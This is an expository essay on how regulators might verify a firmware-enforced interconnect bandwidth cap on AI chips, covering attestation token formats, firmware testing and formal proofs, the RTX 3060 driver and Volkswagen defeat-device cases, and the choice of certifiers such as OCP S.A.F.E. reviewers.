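A regulator that oversees chips from several vendors would not want to interpret a different token for each. The IETF is drafting a common format, usually called AR4SI. In its tenth numbered draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), the verifier summarises its conclusions in a trustworthiness vector of up to eight claims. They cover the device's identity, configuration, running programs, file system, hardware, memory protection, storage protection and data sources.

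Each claim is a whole number from −128 to 127, which falls into one of four tiers. These are the standard values, with examples for the configuration claim:

| Tier | Standard values | Example for configuration |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | 0: not enough evidence for a conclusion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | 2: a known and approved configuration |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | 32: exposes known vulnerabilities |
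| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | 96: exposes unacceptable vulnerabilities |

The other negative numbers are for reasons that a verifier defines itself. If several values apply, the verifier must choose one from the worst tier and, within that tier, prefer a standard value to one of its own.

Voit and colleagues kept the number of claims small so that the verifier, rather than the relying party, would interpret the raw evidence. A property result has the same purpose. But the vector describes security, and a compliant chip can be less secure than a noncompliant one. In the invented fleet, builds A and B enforce the cap but lack an important security fix, so a verifier could give their hardware claim, which includes firmware, a warning value of 32. Build F has the fix but no cap, and could get an affirming value of 2. A regulator that accepted only affirming results would then reject 30,000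 compliant chips and accept an uncapped one. The warning would also reveal that a chip runs build A or B.

The rules for choosing values make it awkward to add the cap to an existing claim. If a verifier defined −2 under configuration as "approved, with a 400 GB/s cap", the standard value 2, for a known and approved configuration, would also apply and take precedence. A verifier could instead define −97 as "no cap", which would override any affirming value. It could also approve only capped configurations, so that 2 implied the cap, but the regulator would have to know about that policy. The cleanest solution is a new claim, which the draft allows later documents to define.

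The format doesn't establish that a verifier's conclusion is correct. Voit and colleagues leave it to the verifier to publish what it evaluates, and they treat any proof of how the verifier reached a particular claim as out of scope for the draft. The draft's privacy section is still placeholder text.

### Separating the evidence from the conclusions

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a more specific format for an Intel TDX virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs attached, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) gives each component its own status and AR4SI vector, and adds an overall status for the system. It also separates evidence claims, which are values copied from the device's report, from verifier claims, which the verifier adds, such as whether a certificate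 is valid or a measurement matches. NVIDIA's version 3.0 token mixes the two.

This should make a property result easier to produce, since a verifier could leave out the evidence claims and sign the rest. But the verifier claims can identify the firmware too. They may include the name of each manifest used, and NVIDIA's manifest names contain exact versions. In the draft's sample token, the list of matched measurements also includes a device identifier. Anyone using the format to hide a version would first have to review it field by field.

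The sample shows that an overall verdict can hide important details. The system and all its components have the status "affirming", even though the details list the Intel platform's security status as "OutOfDate" and cite two Intel security advisories. The verifier also found no reference values for the GPU's fuses or part of its firmware, but still gave the GPU's configuration, programs and hardware a score of 2 each.

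The sample is only an illustration, and it gives two different GPU models in different fields, so it is weak evidence of how a real service would behave. It still matters for a cap set by fuses. Encouragingly, the forum reply and the memory repairs both indicate that NVIDIA's GPUs measure fuses, but a regulator that read only the status could accept a GPU whose fuse measurements nobody had compared with anything.

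The profile also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data with one another over links such as NVLink, but none of its GPU claims shows whether this is true. Anyone relying on the token therefore has to assume that this restriction on communication between chips holds, although a regulator might want to verify something close to it.

### AMD, Google and the missing cap

AMD says that the Instinct MI455X, one of its latest chips, has the basic features needed for attestation, including a hardware root of trust (the built-in component on which its other security checks depend), support for SPDM and a trusted execution environment. The chip can also encrypt traffic on its links to other GPUs. Those links carry up to 3.6 terabytes per second in both directions combined, nine times the invented cap. Operators can divide the network of linked GPUs into isolated groups, which resembles the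 governance proposal to allow fast communication only within a set group of chips. AMD offers this to keep cloud customers apart, though, and a regulator would need a signed measurement of the grouping. SPDM lets a verifier request measurements from the chip, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them records a grouping or a link limit. When AMD (2026) launched the chip's product family, it listed secure boot and encrypted links among the security features, but no attested cap.

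Google's AI chips (TPUs) are harder for an outsider to check. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Google's models on users' private data. A Google security chip called Titan anchors the attestation, which covers everything from the first changeable code to the operating system. Google's own systems check the results against internal reference values before giving a server its credentials. Google publishes hashes of the service's application programs, and an outside auditor has reviewed the design. At the time of the paper, Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Google designed these measures to assure users that their data stays private, not to verify a limit on the hardware.

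None of these companies' published claims or feature lists includes an attested bandwidth cap. The closest item in NVIDIA's GPU token is an optional list of the interfaces that connect a GPU to NVLink switches. This list might help establish which GPUs can exchange data quickly, but it doesn't include speeds. NVIDIA's NVLink6 switch also supports attestation, so a cap enforced in the switch could at least be backed by a signed report.

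Location is the governance property closest to being available in a commercial product. Wccftech reports that NVIDIA has begun to offer software that indicates which country a chip is in. Customers choose whether to install it, so a regulator could not rely on it to detect smuggled chips.

The practical way to attest a cap on today's NVIDIA GPUs would be to build a translator on top of NRAS. The translator would read the full token, check that the attestation passed, and look up the exact driver and VBIOS versions in a list of releases that a certifier had found to enforce the cap. It would then sign a new token containing only the answer. This would work when the listed releases always enforce the cap, as in builds A to D of the invented fleet. For build E, the translator would also need a measurement of the locked setting, but NVIDIA's token has no claim for one.

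## Testing whether the firmware enforces the property

The translator just described needs a list of releases that enforce the cap, so someone has to examine each release before adding it. An examiner might find that the code contains a cap, that the cap is turned on, or that no supported operation exceeds it, and each finding needs different evidence.

| Finding | Evidence for it | In the invented fleet |
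|---|---|---|
| The code contains a cap | A reading of the source or an analysis of the binary, and a hash linking that code to what the chip runs | True of builds A to E |
| The cap is on | The chip's signed report of its firmware, the relevant setting and its lock | True of chips on builds A to D, and on build E with the setting locked |
| No supported operation exceeds the cap | Tests at the limit, measurements from outside the chip, or a proof with stated assumptions | Given in the example, but a real certifier would have to establish it |

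A supported operation is anything the vendor's firmware, driver and tools let an operator do, including resets, updates and repairs. The invented property limits the traffic on the links as well as the contents of the firmware, so it requires the third finding.

### Control, analysis and delegation

*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann et al., 2006) sorts the ways of establishing a property into three kinds. In code control, a trusted component makes the program behave as required, for instance by comparing its inputs and outputs with those the property allows. The paper's example is SELinux, a part of Linux that enforces rules on what programs may do. The machine attests both SELinux and those rules. In code analysis, someone examines the program to derive its properties or to check a claim about them. In delegation, the device proves that a trusted third party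 has certified the property.

Property certificates rely on delegation to a third party, which still has to find out what the firmware does. Chen and colleagues, whose own protocol relies on delegation, concede that it is difficult in practice to determine which properties a configuration enforces.

Semantic remote attestation, the virtual-machine approach from 2004, combines control with analysis. Haldar and colleagues modified a Java virtual machine so that a checker could read every message a file-sharing program sent. The server requesting assurance supplied the checker, which applied two rules. A program announcing itself on the network had to give its own machine's address, and a program offering a file had to have that file. Sending 5,000 messages took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds, with or without the checker. In a second experiment, a project searching for large prime numbers sent its volunteers'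 machines a set of tests for speed and arithmetic precision, and the virtual machine attested the results.

In both experiments, the server could check a program without recognising its hash, but it needed trusted hashes of the virtual machine, its standard libraries and the software beneath them, because someone who altered a library could disable the check. Code control therefore reduces how much software someone has to examine in advance, but they always have to examine some.

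The closest equivalent for AI chips is the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. It would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and handle everything going in or out, so it could in principle limit traffic whatever firmware the AI chip ran. Even the invented build F, which has no cap, would comply if the guarantee processor enforced one. The certifier would then examine the guarantee processor's firmware, which Petrie and colleagues want to be open source, and could largely ignore the chip's own builds. However, Ansari describes the loss of performance from routing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor as an open engineering question. For chips already on sale, the certifier has to analyse and test the vendor's firmware.

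### Examining a bandwidth cap

A sensible first step is to list every path that can set the link rate. Besides the fuses, firmware and settings already discussed, the list would probably include commands from the host computer and the routines that restart a link after a fault or sleep. For each path, the examiner records who can trigger it, which values it accepts and whether the chip's measurements cover it. This can show that none of the listed paths sets a rate above the cap, but it can't rule out a path that the examiner missed, perhaps in a second processor whose code the vendor didn't provide.

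The examiner then reads the source code for those paths, compiles it and checks that the hash matches the one the chips report. Even if the hashes match, a compiler error may have put the same fault into both the vendor's binary and the examiner's, and the source code doesn't show whether the link circuitry acts on the value it receives. If the vendor won't release its source code, the examiner can read it on the vendor's premises or analyse the binary, though analysing the binary is slower and easier to get wrong.

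Debug and recovery modes need their own review, because engineers often build them to bypass normal restrictions. The examiner has to confirm, for each mode, either that the cap still applies or that the chip's signed report shows the mode is active, as NVIDIA's GPU token does for debugging. The review can still miss an undocumented mode that lifts the cap.

The examiner next tries to exceed the limit on real hardware by connecting the chip to as many neighbours as the product allows, sending data over all the links in both directions at once, and counting the bytes. The invented property allows at most 400 megabytes in any millisecond, so the examiner has to count over a sliding window. If the examiner only counted consecutive milliseconds, the chip could send 300 megabytes at the end of one and 300 at the start of the next, and each count would be within the limit even though a one-millisecond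 window straddling the two could contain 600 megabytes.

The test also needs a control, since slow test traffic could keep a chip under the limit even if the cap doesn't work. Traffic can fall well short of a link's advertised rate, as it did on DeepSeek's H800s. In the invented fleet, the examiner could run the same test on a chip with build F. If that chip doesn't exceed 400 GB/s, the test can't show that the cap works on the others.

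Tests can cover only a sample of the conditions a chip will operate under. With ten on/off settings and 20 operating conditions, such as a restart or a failed link, there are $2^{10} \times 20 = 20{,}480$ combinations. At a minute each, testing them all on one rig would take about two weeks per build. The examiner can shorten this by skipping settings that the source review found to have no effect on the links, but then the result depends on the review being right.

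Finally, a device other than the chip being tested should measure the traffic, such as a switch, the receiving chips or an instrument on the link. The H100's built-in traffic counters depend on its firmware, so one fault could affect both the cap and the count. Outside measurement needs no source code and little help from the vendor, and it can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for in the code. However, it can't identify the cause or guarantee that the chip will behave the same way later.

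### A signed driver that removed its own limit

One of NVIDIA's firmware protections failed by accident in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up the company's gaming cards, so it limited how efficiently the new GeForce RTX 3060 could mine. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's drivers would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining efficiency by around 50%. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter*, quoted an NVIDIA spokesperson as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the start-up firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

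Within a month, NVIDIA had removed the mining limit by mistake. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that driver 470.05, a release for developers and Windows testers, lacked part of the limiting code. Two technology publications ran the driver and found they could mine at full speed. NVIDIA confirmed that the driver contained code for internal development that removed the limit "in some configurations", and withdrew it. The cards accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, so people who already had copies could keep using them.

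The handshake was designed to keep out software from other sources, and nothing in Smith's account suggests that it failed. NVIDIA's signature showed where the driver came from, but the limit also depended on how the driver behaved. A regulator that accepted any driver with a valid NVIDIA signature would have accepted 470.05. A list of exact builds that a certifier had tested would have excluded it, provided the attestation covered the driver. NVIDIA's GPU measurements cover the driver only in part.

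The case also shows why a certifier has to repeat its tests for each release. According to Smith, all the earlier drivers for the card had the limit, so a certifier that tested one and assumed later versions would behave the same way would have been wrong within weeks. A simple mining test on the new driver would probably have found the fault, but it might have taken more than one attempt, because the limit disappeared only in some configurations and some of the driver's other checks still worked.

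### Engine software that met the limits only in tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a harder case, because the company designed the software to pass the test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

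The researchers compared emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, with the US standard of about 0.04 grams per kilometre. They also had results from a California government laboratory, which had run two of the cars through the official test on rollers.

| Car | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the standard |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the standard |
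| Vehicle C | Not tested | At or below the standard, except about 10 times in hills |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two cars with the highest emissions were Volkswagens. Both were comfortably within the limit in the laboratory. They emitted more on the road even though the road tests started with warm engines, while the official test starts with a cold engine, which normally emits more.

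These measurements did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Vehicle C also exceeded the standard in hills, so a high reading on one route could have an innocent explanation. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. Some road tests would also have missed the problem. Vehicle B averaged six times the standard on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but it met the standard on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

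The measurements gave regulators a reason to ask questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A defeat device disables or weakens a car's emission controls. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 were affected, and that they emitted up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

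Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the engine controller's firmware and worked out how the software did this (*How They Did It*, 2017). The official US test follows a published speed profile that lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. The software checked the time since the engine started and the distance travelled against stored profiles of known tests. If they didn't match, it weakened some of the emission controls. Regulators had standardised and published the test so that independent laboratories could repeat it fairly, which also made it easy to recognise.

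Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the controller, wrote the defeat device and that Volkswagen enabled it. Carmakers adjusted Bosch's firmware by setting constants and apparently wrote none of the code themselves. A reviewer would therefore have needed both Bosch's code and Volkswagen's constants to tell what a particular car would do. A certifier examining an AI chip may likewise need code from the vendor's suppliers and the equipment maker's settings.

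Contag and colleagues also wrote a program, CurveDiff, that searches firmware for this kind of test detection without running the firmware. They analysed 926 firmware images and found code for a potential defeat device in 406. A blog entry on the study, *How they did it* (2017), reports that 333 of the 406 had at least one active test profile, so the other 73 contained the code but had no active one. CurveDiff confirmed in 247 images that the detection changed the engine's settings for one emission control, which feeds exhaust gas back into the engine.

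Contag and colleagues estimated that analysing the firmware was at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on rollers. But CurveDiff looks for a particular design, and it would not detect the defeat device they also found in the Fiat 500X, which relies on a timer instead of a speed profile. Automated searches are therefore good at finding more examples of a known problem, but a clean result is weak evidence that firmware has no problem. Binary analysis can still be useful evidence in a dispute. In their talk *10 years of Dieselgate*, Domke and Burger describe reverse-engineering dozens of engine controllers and say that courts often agreed that what they found was a defeat device.

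Firmware on an AI chip could recognise a test too, if the certifier always used the same published pattern of traffic. A vendor might have a motive, since customers will generally pay more for a faster chip. The certifier could reduce the risk by varying its test traffic, keeping some of it secret, and measuring chips during ordinary training jobs in data centres. Comparing those measurements with laboratory results would be the closest equivalent to the West Virginia study.

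### What a formal proof can establish

A test checks only some of the firmware's behaviours, while a formal proof covers every behaviour that a mathematical model of the firmware allows. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) developed proof-carrying code, a way to deliver such a proof with the program. They wanted an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to safely run programs from untrusted sources.

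The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy, which sets out what each machine instruction may do. The programmer then supplies the compiled program with a proof that it follows the policy. When the program arrives, the kernel works backwards through its instructions to build up a logical statement called the verification condition, and checks that the proof establishes it. For an instruction $i$ that stores a value $v$ at address $a$, the rule is essentially

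$$VC_i = \mathrm{wr}(a) \wedge VC_{i+1}$$

Here $\mathrm{wr}(a)$ means that the program has permission to write to address $a$, and $VC_{i+1}$ is the condition for the rest of the program, given the new contents of memory. If the statement for the first instruction is provable, the program never writes anywhere it shouldn't.

A certifier could adapt the rule to the invented cap. Suppose that the chip sets the total rate of its direct links from a number stored at address $a_{\text{rate}}$. The policy could then add a condition to every store instruction:

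$$(a = a_{\text{rate}}) \Rightarrow (v \le 400)$$

Firmware with a valid proof could never store a higher rate there, whichever path it followed. The proof would replace much of the manual work of tracing those paths. The chip wouldn't have to carry the proof, because the certifier could check it once and sign a certificate for the firmware's hash.

Necula and Lee tried their method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. They wrote the filters by hand in machine code. The kernel checked each proof in only 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed. Unlike semantic remote attestation, proof-carrying code can handle native code, because the programmer does the difficult reasoning in advance. But the filters were easy cases because they contained no loops. A program with loops needs extra statements about what stays true on each pass. Necula and Lee produced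 the proofs for their filters automatically, but they said that automating proofs in general was one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the recipient has to trust the program that checks the proof and the soundness of the policy, but not whoever wrote the code. He considers a signature from a trusted person weaker, because trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. The RTX 3060 driver is an example of a mistake, and the Volkswagen software is an example of malice.

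The policy and the model behind it can still be wrong. Necula and Lee's model of the processor omits timing and interrupts, which don't matter for deciding whether a program writes to the wrong address but could matter a great deal for a cap. If the firmware stores the cap as one number and the hardware enforces it, the proof can cover that number, and tests can confirm that the hardware applies it. If the firmware enforces the cap itself by counting bytes and pausing the links, the proof must also cover how quickly the firmware reacts. A vendor that wants a provable cap should therefore set it in one place at start-up and lock it.

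Larger systems have needed much more work. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, its developers reported a proof that the C code behaves as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, roughly nine of which went into reusable tools and methods. They assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. The assumptions about the compiler and the start-up code would be awkward for a chip certifier, because the chip reports a hash of compiled firmware and may apply its cap during start-up.

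AI is reducing the cost of this work, since models can now search code for faults and write machine-checked proofs. Proofs suit AI particularly well because the checker rejects any that contain mistakes, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. An AI review without a proof is less useful for certification. If the model finds a code path that appears to set the rate too high, an engineer can confirm it on a chip, but if it finds none, the certifier can't tell whether it missed one. A vendor that wants to keep its source code secret could let a model review it inside a trusted execution environment and release only the finding.

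Even if proofs took less labor, the certifier would still have to do the work that depends on knowing the product: writing the policy, deciding which operations count as supported, confirming that the model matches the hardware, and measuring the links. A valid proof about the wrong limit, such as one that applies separately in each direction, would be useless. The larger gain may be that the certifier could repeat the work more often. At 20 person-years per proof, it would have to assume that a small update leaves the cap intact. If an AI model can repair the proof after each update, the certifier can require a new proof for every build. The vendor would then have no valid proof to submit for a release that had lost its cap, as driver 470.05 lost most of its mining limit.

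## Who certifies that a firmware version has the property

In the hypothetical fleet, the regulator would accept 100,000 chips based on five property certificates. It would not repeat the code review or the link measurements behind those certificates, so it would have to decide whose signature to trust.

### Five possible certifiers

A certifier needs a lot of confidential material to examine proprietary firmware properly. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) lists what a commercial reviewer asks a vendor for, including source code, internal design documents, circuit schematics, board layouts and access to engineers. The certifier needs nothing from operators, because it examines firmware builds and doesn't need to know which chips run them.

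| Certifier | What it must see | Incentives | Who would accept its signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Nothing new, since it already has the code and designs | Wants sales and quick releases, but risks its reputation if a certificate proves false | Its customers, and perhaps its home government |
| Independent laboratory | Source code, designs and test chips, under a confidentiality agreement | Wants repeat business from the vendor, but also has to keep its accreditation | Buyers and regulators that recognise the laboratory |
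| National regulator | The same material, with staff who can assess it | Wants to catch breaches, but may favour domestic firms | Its own government, and probably allies |
| Body run jointly by rival states | The same material, with experts from each state present | Each state wants assurance about the other and secrecy for itself | All the member states |
| Agreed public list, with no certifier | Hashes, plus whatever evidence each party can gather | Each party looks after its own interests | Only the parties that agreed to the list |

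The vendor would be the quickest and cheapest certifier. NVIDIA already publishes signed reference values for each release and could add a statement about a cap. But vendors make mistakes, as NVIDIA did with driver 470.05, and sometimes cheat, as Volkswagen did with its engine software. A vendor's certificate would be most useful as a formal promise with legal penalties for breaking it.

An independent laboratory has less reason to mislead the regulator, but the vendor usually chooses and pays it. IOActive, a firm that reviews firmware, offers clients a long-term partnership in its brochure *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E*. A laboratory that wants another contract may give the vendor the benefit of the doubt in a borderline case, and a vendor that dislikes one laboratory's findings can hire another. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning the laboratory and paying it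 from a common fund.

A government certifier has no such conflict. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2006 that a public authority could certify whether a configuration complies with privacy law. Government certification would work less well for a foreign vendor, which might refuse to give its source code to a government whose intelligence services would like to know about flaws in it.

Rival states could certify firmware through a joint body, but its inspectors could learn how to attack the computers that run it. Brazil and Argentina have run a joint body for nuclear material since 1991, with inspectors from each country checking the other's sites, but weighing uranium doesn't carry this risk. Rival states could instead each appoint a laboratory and accept a build only if both laboratories had signed its certificate. Either state could then block the other's security updates by refusing to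 sign, so the agreement would need a deadline for signing and a way to settle disagreements.

The parties need no certifier if they agree on a list of acceptable firmware versions, and a chip can prove cryptographically that its firmware is on the list. This suits open-source firmware, which each party can check for itself. With proprietary firmware, each party would still depend on the vendor or on someone who had seen the code.

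Within one country, it is probably best for the regulator to define the property and choose the laboratory, and for the laboratory to examine the firmware and sign. Rival states would do better to require two signatures than to wait for a joint institution.

### The Open Compute Project's review programme

The nearest working model comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), a non-profit through which data-centre companies share hardware designs. Large cloud companies used to each audit the devices they bought. In IOActive's *A SAFE Journey to Selling Devices to Cloud and Datacenter Providers* (2023), a former Microsoft security chief recalls how hard it was to assess thousands of devices from hundreds of vendors, while each vendor had to meet the overlapping demands of every customer. When OCP launched a shared programme in October 2023, it pointed out that buyers also tended to commission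 a review only once, so they missed flaws that later patches introduced.

Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023), a vendor picks an approved reviewer and agrees the scope of the review with it. The reviewer examines the device and its firmware, the vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes and writes its reports. The customer gets independent assurance without seeing the source code.

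An OCP committee approves the reviewers. It gives most weight to their sample reports, partly because showing that a flaw probably does not exist takes much more work than showing that one does. A new reviewer serves a year's probation, and later approvals last one to three years. OCP can withdraw approval at any time, for example if a reviewer loses control of its signing key or endorses firmware with built-in passwords. A reviewer cannot audit a vendor that controls it, and it cannot be affiliated with a firm that sells exploits. A regulator could copy these rules almost unchanged.

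Reviews have three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

| Scope | What the reviewer examines | Relevance to a bandwidth cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source code, secure boot, leftover debug functions and attacks through external connections | Whether someone could load firmware without the cap |
| 2 | Boundaries between components inside the device | Whether another processor on the chip could change the cap |
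| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | Whether someone holding the chip could defeat the cap |

A regulator would probably need Scope 3 for the part of the chip that measures firmware, because the operator keeps the chip in its own building. Kondziela and colleagues at the reviewer NCC Group tried to bypass a device's firmware checks using fault injection, which disturbs a chip so that it makes an error. They showed in a short time that such attacks were plausible.

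The review produces a long confidential report for the vendor and a short one for publication. The short report is a signed, machine-readable file that identifies the vendor, the device and the exact firmware by its hash. It also gives the scope and lists each vulnerability with a brief summary and a severity score. In the notation for property certificates, it is roughly

$$\mathrm{cert}(sk_{\text{reviewer}};\ S', F)$$

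where $S'$ identifies the reviewed firmware and $F$ is the list of findings. A property certificate has a property $P'$ in place of $F$. A verifier that receives a chip's measurement could look for a short report with the same hash, and Intel planned a demonstration of this for OCP's 2023 summit.

S.A.F.E. doesn't pass or fail firmware. Kondziela and colleagues explain that it assures buyers only that a reviewer examined the firmware using a common approach. Firmware with serious unfixed flaws can still have a valid short report. In the invented fleet, build F could have a report with no findings, because a missing bandwidth cap isn't a security vulnerability. A review for a regulator would need a threat model that treats the chip's owner as the attacker and removing the cap as an attack.

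The vendor also controls publication. NCC Group releases nothing from a review unless the vendor asks it to, although it can refuse to issue a short report if the vendor withheld too much information. If a flaw will take a long time to fix, the vendor may omit it from the report or hold back the whole report, typically for up to 90 days. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the firmware, or that the vendor disliked the result or is still working on a fix. A regulator would need to receive every result directly from the laboratory.

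### Adoption

AMD and the memory maker SK hynix were the first device vendors to take part. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, reports that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short report, for its Instinct MI300X line of AI chips. SK hynix published a report on a solid-state drive. AMD's pilot shows that an AI chip vendor was willing to try the format, but a prototype covers much less than a review of every release.

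The programme has since spread to other parts of the data centre. AMI (2025), which writes start-up firmware for servers, said it was the first and only independent firmware vendor with S.A.F.E. approval. According to ivision, an approved reviewer, Microsoft now requires a yearly S.A.F.E. review of all start-up firmware (UEFI) that vendors submit for its signature. If so, Microsoft has made a voluntary review effectively compulsory for the many vendors that depend on it. A regulator could likewise make review compulsory for a cap.

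Publicity for the OCP S.A.F.E. programme can make a completed review look like a passing result. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* calls a device "approved" once the reviewer has submitted its report, and Virtium advertises a drive as "OCP S.A.F.E. Certified". EconoTimes' *PUFsecurity’s PUFrt Gains OCP Approval With Two Low-Severity Findings* describes an October 2026 case in which the approved product had two minor weaknesses to fault injection, which a regulator relying on the label would miss.

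Alex Matrosov, founder of the firmware security company Binarly, doubted at the launch that the programme would change much. He told Dark Reading (*OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*) that manual code review is hard to scale and depends heavily on the individual reviewer, and he wanted more automation. Binarly sells automated analysis, but his objection is serious for a regulator that wants every build certified. AI models that can review code have probably made it less serious since 2023.

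### What reviewers found in Caliptra

One of the early reviews covered Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that measures its firmware and proves its identity. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) reported 26 findings after 30 person-days of testing. None was critical, two were high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

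Both high-risk flaws could have undermined attestation. One could have let a malicious component elsewhere on the chip make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image and then run a malicious one. The other could have caused Caliptra to sign an attestation response with a different key from the one in the accompanying certificate. A certifier of bandwidth caps would also have to rule out flaws like these, because testing a build gives no assurance if the chip can report that build while running another.

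By 13 October 2023, a month after testing ended, the developers had fixed 25 of the 26 findings and accepted the risk of the other, which was informational. The reviewers found one of the 25 only when they returned to check the fixes.

The review was also incomplete, even though the code was public and the developers cooperated. Caliptra's firmware had hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, in which the programmer takes over some of the memory checks that Rust normally performs. The reviewers did not have time to examine them all, so they focused on those an attacker could reach. They also had to work from an outdated version of one specification. Reviewing a proprietary AI chip would take more work, so a certificate should state what the certifier did not examine.

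### Minimum requirements from 2026

In January 2026, OCP added a set of minimum requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* explains that vendors declare their own compliance and reviewers check the declarations during a S.A.F.E. review. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that also promotes one company's review service, lists some of the requirements. Devices must block rollback to older firmware, and a root of trust must measure the firmware and make the measurements available through SPDM 1.5 or later. Vendors must sign production firmware with quantum-resistant algorithms.

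These requirements would support a cap, but they concern security, so a regulator would have to write the requirement for the cap itself. That requirement should be stricter about exceptions. A reviewer can document why a device that misses a S.O.L.I.D. requirement is still secure, but a chip that exceeds 400 GB/s doesn't have the property.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Two older schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140, do give a definite result. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, an approved laboratory tests a product against published requirements and a national body certifies the outcome. Roughly 30 countries, not including China or Russia, recognise one another's certificates. Under FIPS 140, laboratories test cryptographic modules and the US and Canadian governments validate them.

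Both schemes are slow. A Common Criteria evaluation commonly takes several months and can take over a year. FIPS 140 validation has often taken more than a year, much of it spent waiting for government reviewers. The requirements can also be old by the time a laboratory applies them. NIAP, which runs Common Criteria in the United States, reports that a laboratory finished evaluating a line of encrypted drives in July 2026 against requirements dated February 2019.

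A certificate under either scheme covers only the version the laboratory tested. After a patch, a Common Criteria vendor can submit an analysis of the change, and the national body may extend the certificate if the effect on security is minor. A major change needs a new evaluation. Under FIPS 140, a patched module generally loses its validated status until the vendor resubmits it. An organisation that must use validated modules may then have to either keep the vulnerable version or install the patch and lose validation.

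### The life of a property certificate

A property certificate needs more detail than a firmware hash and the words "cap enabled". For build E in the invented fleet, it might contain the following:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Full text of the 400 GB/s limit, including the links covered and the averaging period |
| Configuration | Hash of build E's firmware, with the cap setting locked |
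| Hardware | The chip model and revisions that the certifier tested |
| Evidence | Source review and link measurements, but no formal proof |
| Exclusions | Physical attacks on the chip; traffic over PCIe |
| Dates | Signed 1 March 2027, expires 1 September 2027 |
| Withdrawal | Where to find the certifier's current list of withdrawn certificates |

An expiry date limits the harm if the certifier closes or a verifier misses a withdrawal notice, but it also creates work. With a 90-day limit, the certifier would have to issue about 20 renewals a year for the fleet's five certificates. If a clerical delay let build C's certificate lapse, 30,000 chips would fail attestation although nothing about them had changed. Six months seems more reasonable, with a short check at each renewal for flaws that researchers have reported since the last signature.

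Every update needs a new certificate because it has a new hash. S.A.F.E. likewise requires a review of every production version, but follow-up reviews are shorter. According to Kondziela and colleagues, the vendor describes what has changed since the last reviewed release, and the reviewer concentrates on the new features. Relying on the vendor's description would be risky for a cap, because the vendor may have removed the cap without noticing, as happened with driver 470.05. The certifier should work out the differences from the code and repeat the link test.

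The certifier should withdraw a certificate when a flaw lets the operator bypass the cap. AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw in its EPYC server processors that could let a privileged attacker enable an on-chip debug interface. A similar flaw in an AI chip might justify withdrawal, because the operator already has privileged access and might be able to lift the cap through the debug interface. A flaw that only let an outsider crash the chip would justify a patch but not withdrawal, because the cap would still hold.

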